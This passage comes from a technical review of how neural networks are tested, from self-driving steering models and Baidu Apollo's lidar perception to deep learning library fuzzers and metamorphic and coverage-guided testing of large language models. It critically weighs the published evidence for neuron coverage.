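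The failure counts for simple transformations also depend heavily on λ, falling from 330 to 3 when λ rises from 5 to 10. The same change leaves 2,801 of the fog failures and 597 of those from the guided search, which means that many failures in these two groups are large steering errors.

The developers counted a case as a false alarm if they looked at the image and judged the network's steering angle safe. They found only 130, or about 2%. Nobody outside the team checked the images, and nobody used them to drive a real or simulated car.

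DeepTest's guided search applies two random transformations to an image, keeps the result if it activates new neurons, and then alters it again. From 100 seeds it produced 1,339 images across the three networks. If the 820 failures come from those images, about 61% of the images failed. Coverage may have contributed little to this high rate, since the changes build up without limit and Tian and colleagues ran no random search for comparison.

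DeepTest also argues that neuron coverage reflects how a network behaves because it correlates with the steering angle. The correlation was 0.78 for the Epoch model but −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. Even a strong correlation with the steering angle would not show that coverage is related to errors.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, objected that DeepTest's fog looks like smoke over a dimmed photograph and its rain like lines drawn on top. They used UNIT, a generative network that learns from two unmatched sets of pictures. They took one set from Udacity's sunny recordings and the other from YouTube, with 1,000 frames of heavy snow or hard rain. UNIT encodes both kinds of scene in one latent space, so it can encode a sunny road and decode it as a snowy one.

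DeepRoad compares the network's angle on the new image with its own angle on the original. A failure is a difference larger than a chosen tolerance:

| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn's results in rain are suspicious. If the steering angles in the data run from −25° to 25°, as in the DeepTest experiments, a difference of 40° covers most of the range from full left to full right. All 5,279 of Autumn's failures were at least that large. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn is less stable because it does not use earlier frames, but its preprocessing computes optical flow, the apparent movement between frames. If UNIT draws rain differently in each frame, the flow would contain movement that never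 happened, and Autumn could fail on every artificial video even if it handles real rain well enough.

The researchers judged the realism of the images by eye and reported no outside confirmation of the failures. Their results are good evidence that the networks are sensitive to these images, but weaker evidence of how the networks would drive in snow.

### Obstacles that disappear from Apollo

Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, runs on real cars. Its inputs include data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces more than 100,000 points per frame. Apollo discards the points outside the drivable road, and a neural network then detects obstacles among the rest.

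In 2018, two software-testing researchers derived a metamorphic relation from this design: a few stray points outside the road, such as those from insects or sensor noise, should not make an obstacle on the road disappear. For each test, they added random points outside the road to 1,000 recorded frames and counted the obstacles again.

| Points added | Frames in which Apollo found fewer obstacles |
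|---|---|
| 10 | 27 (2.7%) |
| 100 | 121 (12.1%) |
| 1,000 | 335 (33.5%) |

This was unguided generation. In one frame, ten extra points made a pedestrian disappear. In another, 1,000 points removed three cars.

The rates are approximate. The researchers compared only the number of obstacles, so a frame passed if Apollo lost a real car and detected a false one. But some obstacles that disappeared may have been false detections.

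The researchers reported the problem on Apollo's GitHub page on March 10, 2018, as issue 3341. Nine days later, Apollo's perception team acknowledged that "It might happen" and suggested training on altered data. The experiment left out Apollo's tracker, which follows obstacles from frame to frame and may make up for a brief gap in detection. The team therefore confirmed a fault in single frames, which may or may not cause a collision. The failures reported in DeepTest and DeepRoad have no comparable confirmation from the systems' developers.

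In *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module*, Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2023) found that Apollo's camera software detected obstacles inconsistently when they changed the brightness of parts of a scene.

Even a mistaken metamorphic relation can expose a real fault. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Center for Experimental Software Engineering in Maryland rotated simulated scenes and expected a drone to fly the same way in each. They rotated everything except the sun, so in some scenes a shadow fell on the landing pad and the drone had trouble landing. The scenes were not equivalent, but a drone should be able to land despite shadows. The researchers fixed the problem with a better vision sensor.

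### Do errors on single images predict driving failures?

A steering network's output affects the next image it receives. If it steers slightly too far left, the car moves left and the camera captures the road from a new position. A test on recorded images misses this effect, because the next frame is the same whatever the network does.

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, compared offline and online testing in a commercial driving simulator. They generated 90 scenarios with different roads, weather and traffic. For each scenario, they tested three steering networks offline, on a fixed sequence of simulated images, and then online, with each network driving.

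The two pass marks were meant to be equivalent. A drive failed if the car moved about a metre or more from the centre of its lane. At 30 km/h, a car covers 22.5 metres in 2.7 seconds, the estimated reaction time of a driver. A constant error of 2.5° over that distance moves the car about a metre sideways, so the image test failed if the average error was 2.5° or more.

| Network | Both tests passed | Only the drive failed | Only the image test failed | Both tests failed |
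|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The two tests disagreed in 46% to 63% of scenarios, depending on the network. The image test detected 74 of the 224 failed drives. In one scenario every error was below 1°, but the errors added up until the car was more than 1.5 metres off centre.

When the image test failed, the drive almost always failed too (74 of 76 cases), but 83% of all drives failed, so a high rate was likely anyway. The simulator may also have caused some of the failures. In a separate check, Chauffeur's average error on simulated images differed from its error on similar real images by more than 2.5° in a third of the comparisons, and was always higher on the simulated ones.

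Ul Haq and colleagues then looked for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, under which the image test could replace the drive. They found none in which the two tests agreed with a probability above 71%.

Errors can also have less effect on driving than an image test suggests. In a system with separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, the later modules may compensate for a mistake. *MoDitector* (2025) added random noise to the output of each module in such a system. Unless the noise was extreme, it seldom caused the whole system to fail.

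**Tests on a full-size car.** Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the comparison using a Volkswagen Passat on a public street. They tested a network that steers from camera images and a modular system that uses lidar. They applied 72 alterations, including blur, glare, snow and missing lidar points, first to recorded data and then to the live sensor signals while the car drove at 20 km/h past parked cars.

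Live testing limits which alterations a tester can use. The software had to change each camera image within 33 milliseconds and each lidar frame within 200. Two detailed simulations of snow took an average of 22 and 36 seconds per lidar frame. The researchers replaced such models with a simple rule, under which a point at distance d survives with probability

P(d) = e^(−αd)

If α is 0.02 per metre, for example, 82% of the points at 10 metres and 37% of those at 50 metres remain. The rule reproduces the loss of distant points but does not model the physics of individual snowflakes.

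Error on recorded images had a correlation of 0.56 with failure on the road for the camera network, and lost detections had a correlation of 0.40 with failure for the lidar system. Recorded data can therefore help choose what to test on the road, but individual results can be badly misleading. With one method of thinning the lidar points, the system kept only 74% of its detections on recorded data, yet the car finished the route at the highest severity. The system kept 97% with another method, but the car had collisions at the two higher severities.

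These individual contrasts are uncertain because the study included only 119 test drives, about one per setting, and a single drive can fail by chance. The researchers also report that none of the five settings with the largest image errors was among the five with the highest failure rates. If each setting had only one run, this result means little because many settings would tie at a failure rate of 100%.

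The drives suggest why lost detections are hard to interpret. Parked cars sometimes vanished from the lidar system's output for a few frames and then reappeared. Lambertenghi and colleagues think that even a brief gap may cause a collision. If so, single-frame faults like those in Apollo could matter on the road, depending on how well the tracker fills the gaps.

They also retrained the camera network with one randomly altered copy of each training image, then compared it with the original in real driving. With clean glass and ordinary light, both versions completed all three runs. On wet ground, with mud or raindrops on the windscreen, and in sun glare, the retrained network completed all 12 runs and the original completed one. This is strong evidence that artificial alterations can prepare a network for real conditions, and the method used no coverage metric. Some doubt remains because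 training and testing took place on the same street, although in different seasons, and because the study had no control network with the same amount of extra training on unaltered images.

Most research on this gap does not include such a test. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving. Only 61 used more than one kind of measure, such as sensor realism together with driving behaviour or safety outcomes. A more realistic picture does not guarantee that the simulated car will fail where the real one does. Simulators can miss real failures and produce failures that never happen on a road.

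### Commercial services

Outsiders can send inputs to a commercial translation or moderation service but usually can't see the network behind it, so they can't measure neuron coverage. They can still test the service using metamorphic relations.

For a translation service, a tester might change one word and expect the rest of the translation to stay the same. Someone who knows both languages has to check any other changes, because some are correct. For example, changing "car" to "truck" in an English sentence correctly changes the French article from "une" to "un". For a moderation service, a tester might replace a letter in a banned insult with a similar-looking digit and expect the service to still block it. This test is valid only if people can still read the insult.

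The researchers who tested Apollo had also used metamorphic relations to test Google Maps. One relation was that avoiding toll roads should not produce a better route than the unrestricted search. They found many violations. In another case, Google Maps returned a 4.9-mile route between two points almost in the same place. The researchers considered this an obvious error, although such a route can be correct, for example if the points lie on opposite sides of a motorway.

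### Crashes and wrong numbers in deep learning libraries

Developers build networks from operations in libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. These libraries are ordinary software, and a bug in one operation can affect every network that uses it.

A crash is a good oracle here, but a tester must distinguish it from an error raised deliberately to reject invalid input. For example, PyTorch's function for multiplying batches of matrices accepts only three-dimensional arrays, so it correctly stops with an error message if the second array has two dimensions. A fuzzer that counted every such error as a bug would produce mostly false alarms.

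Fuzzers also waste time on inputs that the library rejects. ACETest, a fuzzer for deep learning libraries, reads the source code to work out which inputs each function accepts, but on average only 29% of the inputs it generates are valid. Molina, Naziri and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Deep Learning Library Testing with Machine Learning*, trained a classifier for each of 183 functions to predict validity from the shapes of the arrays and the other arguments. Running only the inputs that the classifiers accepted raised the valid share to 61%.

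In their test of one TensorFlow function, ACETest ran 5,000 inputs in 32 seconds without this filter, and 235 of them were valid. With the filter, it ran 332 inputs in 10 seconds, and 143 were valid. The filter nearly doubled the number of valid inputs per second but apparently discarded about 40% of the valid ones, any of which might have exposed a bug. Across the functions, Molina and colleagues report that ACETest still found more than 90% of the bugs as long as at least a tenth of the classifier's training examples were valid.

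Ordinary code coverage is useful for fuzzing a library such as PyTorch because it distinguishes inputs that fail the checks at the start of a function from inputs that pass them and run new lines. An image classifier has no such checks, and every image runs the same code. The bugs that code coverage helps find in PyTorch are therefore not evidence that neuron coverage helps find errors in networks built with it.

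Some fuzzers for deep learning libraries generate whole networks as test inputs, run each one in several libraries, and compare the results. *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Heuristic Guidance Based on Multiple Model Measurements* (Zou, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) introduced DLMMM, which favours networks that run quickly, have exposed problems before and contain many different combinations of operations. It measures this variety by counting distinct pairs of connected operations. For example, a chain of convolution, ReLU, convolution and ReLU has three connected pairs but only two distinct ones.

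DLMMM found 19 new crashes in TensorFlow, PyTorch and MindSpore. The libraries' developers confirmed 16 of them and fixed two in the next version. These crashes are much firmer evidence of faults than a count of misclassified images, because a developer can rerun a crash and find the line of code that caused it.

DLMMM also found 175 cases in which a library returned NaN or two libraries disagreed. A small disagreement can be harmless, because libraries may add numbers in different orders and round differently. A NaN is a clearer sign of a problem, as in the TensorFuzz experiments, but a generated network may contain a calculation that really is undefined.

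Before building DLMMM, Zou and colleagues ran four older tools for six hours each. Gandalf, which uses a grammar and reinforcement learning to generate networks, found 47 bugs. COMET, which searches for networks that cover more types of operation, found 19. LEMON found one and Muffin found none. The researchers counted these bugs themselves, without confirmation from developers.

Gandalf's lead may be partly due to speed, since its networks averaged fewer than six operations. The faster half of its networks took 110 seconds of running time per bug, and the slower half took 794.

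The evidence for favouring variety is weaker. Zou and colleagues found correlations of 0.32, 0.21 and 0.09 between variety and a score for how well a network exposes bugs. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the score, and the 0.21 comes from Muffin, which found no bugs. Also, when a network triggers a crash or a NaN, its score is the average of the numbers in its random input, which has nothing to do with the bug.

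None of these comparisons ran the same library fuzzer with and without coverage guidance, so they don't show how many of the bugs would have been missed without it.

### Industrial tools and practice

At least one industrial toolkit uses neuron coverage. MindArmour, the security toolkit for Huawei's deep learning library MindSpore, includes a coverage-guided fuzzer. MindSpore's guide to version 1.9, *Testing Model Security Using Fuzz Testing*, lists the same five coverage metrics that DeepHunter offers. The fuzzer can blur or rotate images, add noise to them, and apply gradient-based attacks such as FGSM and PGD.

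The guide's example uses a LeNet digit classifier and 100 MNIST seeds. Fuzzing raised k-multisection coverage from 31.5% to 43.8%, and the network classified 44.5% of the generated images correctly. Almost any set of extra images would have raised coverage, so the increase is weak evidence of greater diversity, which is how the guide interprets it. The failures are also weak evidence for coverage guidance, because the mutations include attacks designed to cause errors and a 90-degree rotation that makes some digits hard to recognise. The example shows how to run the tool and includes no unguided run for comparison.

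Companies that test self-driving cars seem to rely on measures other than neuron coverage. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine specialists at nine companies in six countries. The measures they describe include collisions, interventions, success rates, passenger comfort and coverage of driving scenarios. Scenario coverage concerns situations on the road, such as a pedestrian crossing in rain, not which neurons were active.

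The specialists decide when to stop testing by combining requirements, test results, distance driven and their own judgement. Several said they could not tell when they had covered enough scenarios. Neuron coverage does not solve this problem, because tests on a sunny road can activate every neuron without including any snow.

The interviews are useful evidence about which problems testers face, but seven of the nine interviewees came through the researchers' existing contacts, so the sample may not represent the industry. Some failures occurred only occasionally, and the testers could not reproduce them. One engineer said that networks sometimes behaved differently after conversion to run on a car's computer. Input fuzzing can search for images on which the original and converted networks disagree, as TensorFuzz did for a quantized network.

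## Tests for language models

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Testers can still alter a seed input and check the model's answer, but both steps are harder with text than with images.

Pixels have numerical values, so a fuzzer can brighten an image slightly and set a numerical limit on the change. Text can't be changed as gradually, because the smallest edit adds, deletes or replaces a whole character. The size of an edit is also a poor measure of how much it changes the meaning. Adding "not" can reverse what a sentence says, while a paraphrase may replace nearly every word and keep the meaning.

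The output is also harder to judge. A classifier picks from a fixed list, but a language model can summarise an article well in many ways. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same question may get different answers on two runs. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) survey 93 studies in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* and describe the resulting trade-off. A metamorphic relation that is too weak misses failures, and one that is too strict produces false alarms, because even a close paraphrase may deserve a different answer.

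### One question and three rewordings

Suppose a model answers "Santiago" when a tester asks for the capital of Chile. A tester who doesn't know the right answer can still reword the question and require that

meaning of f(q′) = meaning of f(q)

where q is the original question, q′ is the reworded one, and f gives the model's answer. The answers in this table are illustrative.

| Rewording | Model's answer | Relation | Correct verdict |
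|---|---|---|---|
| Which city is the capital of Chile? | Santiago | Holds | Pass |
| What is the captial of Chile? | Valparaíso | Broken | Real failure |
| What is the apitpul of Chile? | The word "apitpul" is unfamiliar | Broken | False alarm |

Most people can read "captial", so the second answer is a real failure. The third rewording comes from *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), where a misspelling step turned "capital" into "apitpul". Few people would recognise that word, so the model's failure to answer is not an error.

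The tester also needs a rule for deciding when two answers mean the same thing. "Santiago" and "Chile's capital is Santiago, although its Congress meets in Valparaíso" are both correct but look very different. Cho and colleagues converted free-text answers into vectors with a small language model and treated two answers as equivalent if their vectors' similarity was above 0.8. For relations that require a different answer, they used a threshold of 0.4. They chose these values to reduce false alarms, but missed about a quarter of the real failures in a preliminary sample as a result.

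Randomness can break the relation too. Suppose a model answers "Santiago" 95% of the time and "Valparaíso" 5% of the time, however the tester words the question. If the tester asks the original and reworded questions once each, the answers will differ in 9.5% of cases (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), even though the rewording has no effect. Zheng and colleagues recommend running each version several times and comparing the distributions of answers.

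### Half a million metamorphic tests

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations for 24 language tasks. Most require an equivalent answer, but some require the answer to change in a particular way. For example, putting a review's nouns and adjectives in capitals should strengthen its sentiment score.

They ran 36 of these relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, using 1,000 inputs for each of four tasks. About 18% of the 561,267 tests broke the relation. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes 2. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

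The inputs came from labelled datasets, so the relations can be compared with ordinary testing. The last column of this table is approximate because it is calculated from rounded percentages.

| Task | Tests that broke the relation | Original answer wrong, by the label | Wrong answers that the relation also flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 12% | 24% | 13% |
| Deciding whether one statement follows from another | 17% | 29% | 21% |
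| Scoring sentiment | 25% | 18% | 28% |
| Naming the relationship between two things in a text | 32% | 87% | 34% |

(The 87% is inflated, because many pairs have several correct relationships and the study kept one at random as the label.)

The relations missed most wrong answers because a model passes the test if it makes the same mistake before and after a rewording. In about 11% of all tests, the model violated the relation even though its original answer was right. Cho and colleagues consider these violations faults that checking against the labels did not reveal, but some must be false alarms.

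They examined 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real failures and the other 38% false alarms. Applying that rate to all the tests would reduce the 18% failure rate to about 11%. The correction is rough because they sampled three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so rare kinds of violation counted as much as common ones.

The most common cause of false alarms was a rewording that changed the text too much or too little. Others came from comparing the answers. In the question-answering task, 31% of false alarms arose because the similarity score treated two ways of saying that the answer was unknown as different answers. In the relationship task, 24% arose because several answers were correct. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

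Among 1,000 reported violations, a developer would have to find and discard about 380 false alarms. Cho and colleagues describe the extra faults as coming "at zero human cost", but this is true only if nobody has to sort the reports.

Rerunning the tests does not separate real failures from false alarms either. When the researchers repeated every failing test nine more times, 62% failed in most of the ten runs and 28% failed in all ten. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern, but more than a third of the tests failed in half the runs or fewer. Real failures and false alarms were about equally likely to recur every time (21% and 23%). False alarms from bad rewordings recurred every time in 46% of cases, because a nonsensical question causes a failure on every run.

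Failure rates ranged from 0% to 80% and depended much more on the relation than on the model. The highest rate came from swapping two things with a one-way relationship. If a model outputs that Anna is Ben's mother, it should output that Ben is Anna's child when the tester swaps the names. This relation is logically sound, and Cho and colleagues recommend it because it produces many failures and few false alarms. They also recommend the relation about capital letters, which is more doubtful. A model that gives "a great film" and "a GREAT FILM" the same score violates this relation, but that counts as a mistake only if one accepts that capitals should change the score.

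*LLMORPH* (2026) presents LLMorph, a testing tool that needs no labelled data. According to the paper, testers can also apply it to their own tasks, which is useful for a company that has adapted a model to its own documents.

### Comparing results instead of wording

Some newer methods compare outcomes instead of free text. Zheng and colleagues describe MRSQLGen, which tests models that turn questions into database queries. It rewords the question, runs the query the model writes for each version, and compares the results, because different queries can return the same rows. ReliabilityBench applies the same idea to agents, models that take actions with software tools, by checking whether they reach equivalent end states.

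Another method, Drowzee, applies logical rules to facts from a knowledge base to create questions whose answers follow from those facts. If the knowledge base records that one town is north of a second and the second is north of a third, the first must be north of the third. Because Drowzee does not reword questions, the expected answer does not depend on a paraphrase keeping its meaning, but it is only as reliable as the stored facts.

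### CoCoFuzzing and models of program code

Program code is easier to alter safely than ordinary prose, because a tester can change its text without changing what it computes. *CoCoFuzzing* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2021) used this property in an early coverage-guided fuzzer for models that read Java methods. Of the three models tested, NeuralCodeSum writes a short summary of a method, while CODE2SEQ and CODE2VEC suggest a name for it.

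The fuzzer has ten operators:

- add an unused variable;
- add and subtract the same number, so that `x = 1.0` becomes `x = 1.0 + 0.1 - 0.1`;
- add zero to a number;
- repeat an assignment;
- insert an `if`, `if-else`, `switch`, `for` or `while` block that can never run (five operators);
- rename a variable.

Most of these transformations preserve the program's behaviour, but repeating an assignment may not. Wei and colleagues exclude assignments that call another method, yet repeating `x = x + 1` also changes the result.

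At each step, CoCoFuzzing tries all ten operators and keeps the version that activates the most new neurons compared with the program so far. It stops after three steps, which keeps the inserted code below about 30% of the program. The unguided baseline also takes three steps but applies one random operator at each.

The table compares the two with the most damaging single operator, applied once per program. NeuralCodeSum's score is BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text. The other two scores are F1 scores for the words in the suggested name. Lower scores mean the tests caused more errors.

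| Model | Original programs | Random, up to three changes | Coverage-guided, up to three changes | Most damaging single operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralCodeSum | 40.82 | 8.59 | 6.20 | 6.02 (unreachable `if`) |
| CODE2SEQ | 71.16 | 63.36 | 55.46 | 58.65 (unreachable `if-else`) |
| CODE2VEC | 47.68 | 42.93 | 34.53 | 41.04 (unreachable `while`) |

Coverage guidance beat random choice on every model, but it had ten options at each step and the baseline had one. Much of the difference may simply come from unreachable blocks. Inserting a single unreachable block lowered performance more than three random changes did on all three models, and slightly more than the guided search did on NeuralCodeSum (last column). Unreachable blocks also activated the most new neurons, so the guided search probably chose them often. A fuzzer that always inserted them might do nearly as well without measuring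 coverage.

Wei and colleagues also trained each model on 10,000 methods, with and without altered copies, and tested it on unaltered programs. Random copies raised NeuralCodeSum's score from 16.50 to 20.32, and guided copies raised it to 22.30. CODE2VEC's score rose from 11.54 to 15.13 with random copies and 15.48 with guided ones, so nearly all of its gain came from having altered copies at all. Only CODE2SEQ gained more from the guidance than from random copies. Its score rose from 22.98 to 23.16 with random copies and 25.01 with guided ones.

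### What to count in a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention module, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. The modules produce new outputs for every token, so a coverage metric needs a rule for combining those outputs.

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats the outputs of both modules as neurons and averages each one over all the tokens in the input. This gives one value per neuron for each text, as in an image classifier, but it can hide neurons that are active on only a few tokens. If a neuron outputs 0.9 on one token and 0 on the other 19, its average is 0.045, and it counts as inactive at every threshold used in the paper.

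Xie, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LeCov*, keep the steps separate. Their simplest metric counts a neuron as covered if it exceeds a threshold h at any step while the model writes its answer:

coverage = |{n ∈ N : φₜ(x, n) > h for some test x and step t}| / |N|

Here φₜ(x, n) is the output of neuron n at step t. LeCov has nine metrics in all:

- Three count neurons that are active at some step, active at more than a set number of steps, or among the most active in their layer.
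- Four apply k-multisection coverage to the output of each attention head, one of the parallel parts of an attention module, summarised by its mean, variance, skewness or kurtosis.
- Two do the same for the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured by entropy or likelihood.

The computing resources a metric needs depend on what it has to store. Neuron coverage needs only one mark per neuron, but NLC, which is based on how neurons vary together, needs a value for every pair of neurons in a layer, or about 16.8 million values for a layer with 4,096 outputs. Ren and colleagues ruled out metrics that track every combination of several neurons because the resources they need grow exponentially. *RACC* (2026) describes the older neuron metrics in general as impractical for large language models.

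A large network can still reach full coverage quickly. Ren and colleagues ran 5,000 ordinary texts through BERT, an early transformer from Google, and measured neuron coverage of 100% at a threshold of 0.25 and 83% at 0.75. In the LeCov experiments, 1,000 altered questions activated 99.6% of the neurons in a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters.

### Coverage and wrong answers

Ren and colleagues tested whether only altered texts that cause errors raise coverage, or whether any altered text does. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 altered copies that it still classified correctly or 5,000 that it misclassified. The table shows the increase in coverage, in percentage points, for decoder-only transformers, such as Llama, which are built to write text, and encoder-only transformers, such as BERT, which are mostly used to classify it.

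| Metric | Decoder-only, still right | Decoder-only, now wrong | Encoder-only, still right | Encoder-only, now wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| k-multisection, k = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 |
| Strong activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 | 19.4 | 20.1 |

Across all the metrics and models, errors added only about 0.3 percentage points more coverage than harmless changes did. The differences in the table are statistically significant but too small to help a tester find errors. They may also overstate the effect, because the attacks that caused the errors may have altered the texts more than the harmless changes did. Repetition alone also raises coverage. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024), adding synonymous questions to a test set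 raised five metrics by 3% to 33%.

Coverage was better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared ordinary texts with sets of near-duplicates, as Yuan and colleagues had done with images. The metrics ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 classification cases. They also usually scored a set with two classes higher than a set of the same size with one. NLC had ranked the sets correctly on every classifier in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, but it did so on only one of three transformers here. The version of NLC that ignores inputs that lower the score ranked them correctly on two.

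Xie and colleagues tested how well each LeCov metric picked out ordinary questions that a model answered untruthfully. They ranked questions by the metric, selected the top 5%, 10% or 15%, and scored the selection, with lower scores being better. For the model Vicuna and a selection of 5%, likelihood coverage did better than random selection on the quiz dataset TriviaQA (0.42 compared with 0.52) but worse on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google (about 0.68 compared with 0.55).

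Counting neurons that stay active over many steps was more consistent, beating random selection on all three question sets with Vicuna, though usually by less than 0.1. DeepGini, which needs only the model's confidence, also gave mixed results, so its good record on image classifiers does not guarantee good results on language models.

### Coverage as a guide for altering text

Ren and colleagues then used coverage to guide a fuzzer that replaces words with synonyms, changes tenses and repeats words. It started from 1,000 texts and made 10,000 mutants.

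| Guide | Mutants classified wrongly | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | Not given |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| Any of the three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

Guiding the fuzzer by neuron coverage made almost no difference to the number of failures, but accepting a gain on any of the three metrics raised it by 29%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the metrics complement each other. Accumulated changes could also explain the pattern, because the unguided fuzzer appears to alter only the original texts, while a guided fuzzer also alters the mutants it keeps. Accepting a gain on any of the three metrics keeps more mutants than using one, so more texts are changed several times. Neuron coverage is often nearly full at the start, so a fuzzer guided by it would keep the fewest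 mutants. Texts changed several times are also more likely to have lost their original meaning.

The comparison gave each method the same number of mutants but not the same amount of time. If the 265 seconds are added to the time for an unguided run, guidance finds more failures per hour only when the unguided run takes longer than about 15 minutes. On translation and summarisation, the reported times rose to between 36 minutes and more than two hours. BLEU scores on these tasks fell by 10.65% with guidance from all three metrics and by 7.11% without guidance. The reference texts were written for the original inputs, so BLEU can fall simply because an altered input has a different meaning.

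The LeCov experiment has a better control, because its unguided version also keeps some passing mutants, chosen at random. With the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on NQ-Open, 86% of tests failed when the simplest neuron metric guided the fuzzer, compared with 60% under random choice. This is the strongest result for coverage guidance on a language model, but the failures are doubtful. The fuzzer deletes, inserts and swaps words at random, and Xie and colleagues report no check that the altered questions kept their answers. Deleting "not" from "Which planets do not have moons?", for example, reverses the correct answer. The published algorithm also counts every wrong answer as a failure, even when the model got the original question wrong.

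*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) applies coverage to the prompt that describes the task, in order to test programs written by language models. Test generation guided by prompt coverage uncovered over 30% more faults than generation guided by code coverage. The faults are in the generated programs, which a tester can run and check directly, so the method avoids having to interpret a model's neurons.
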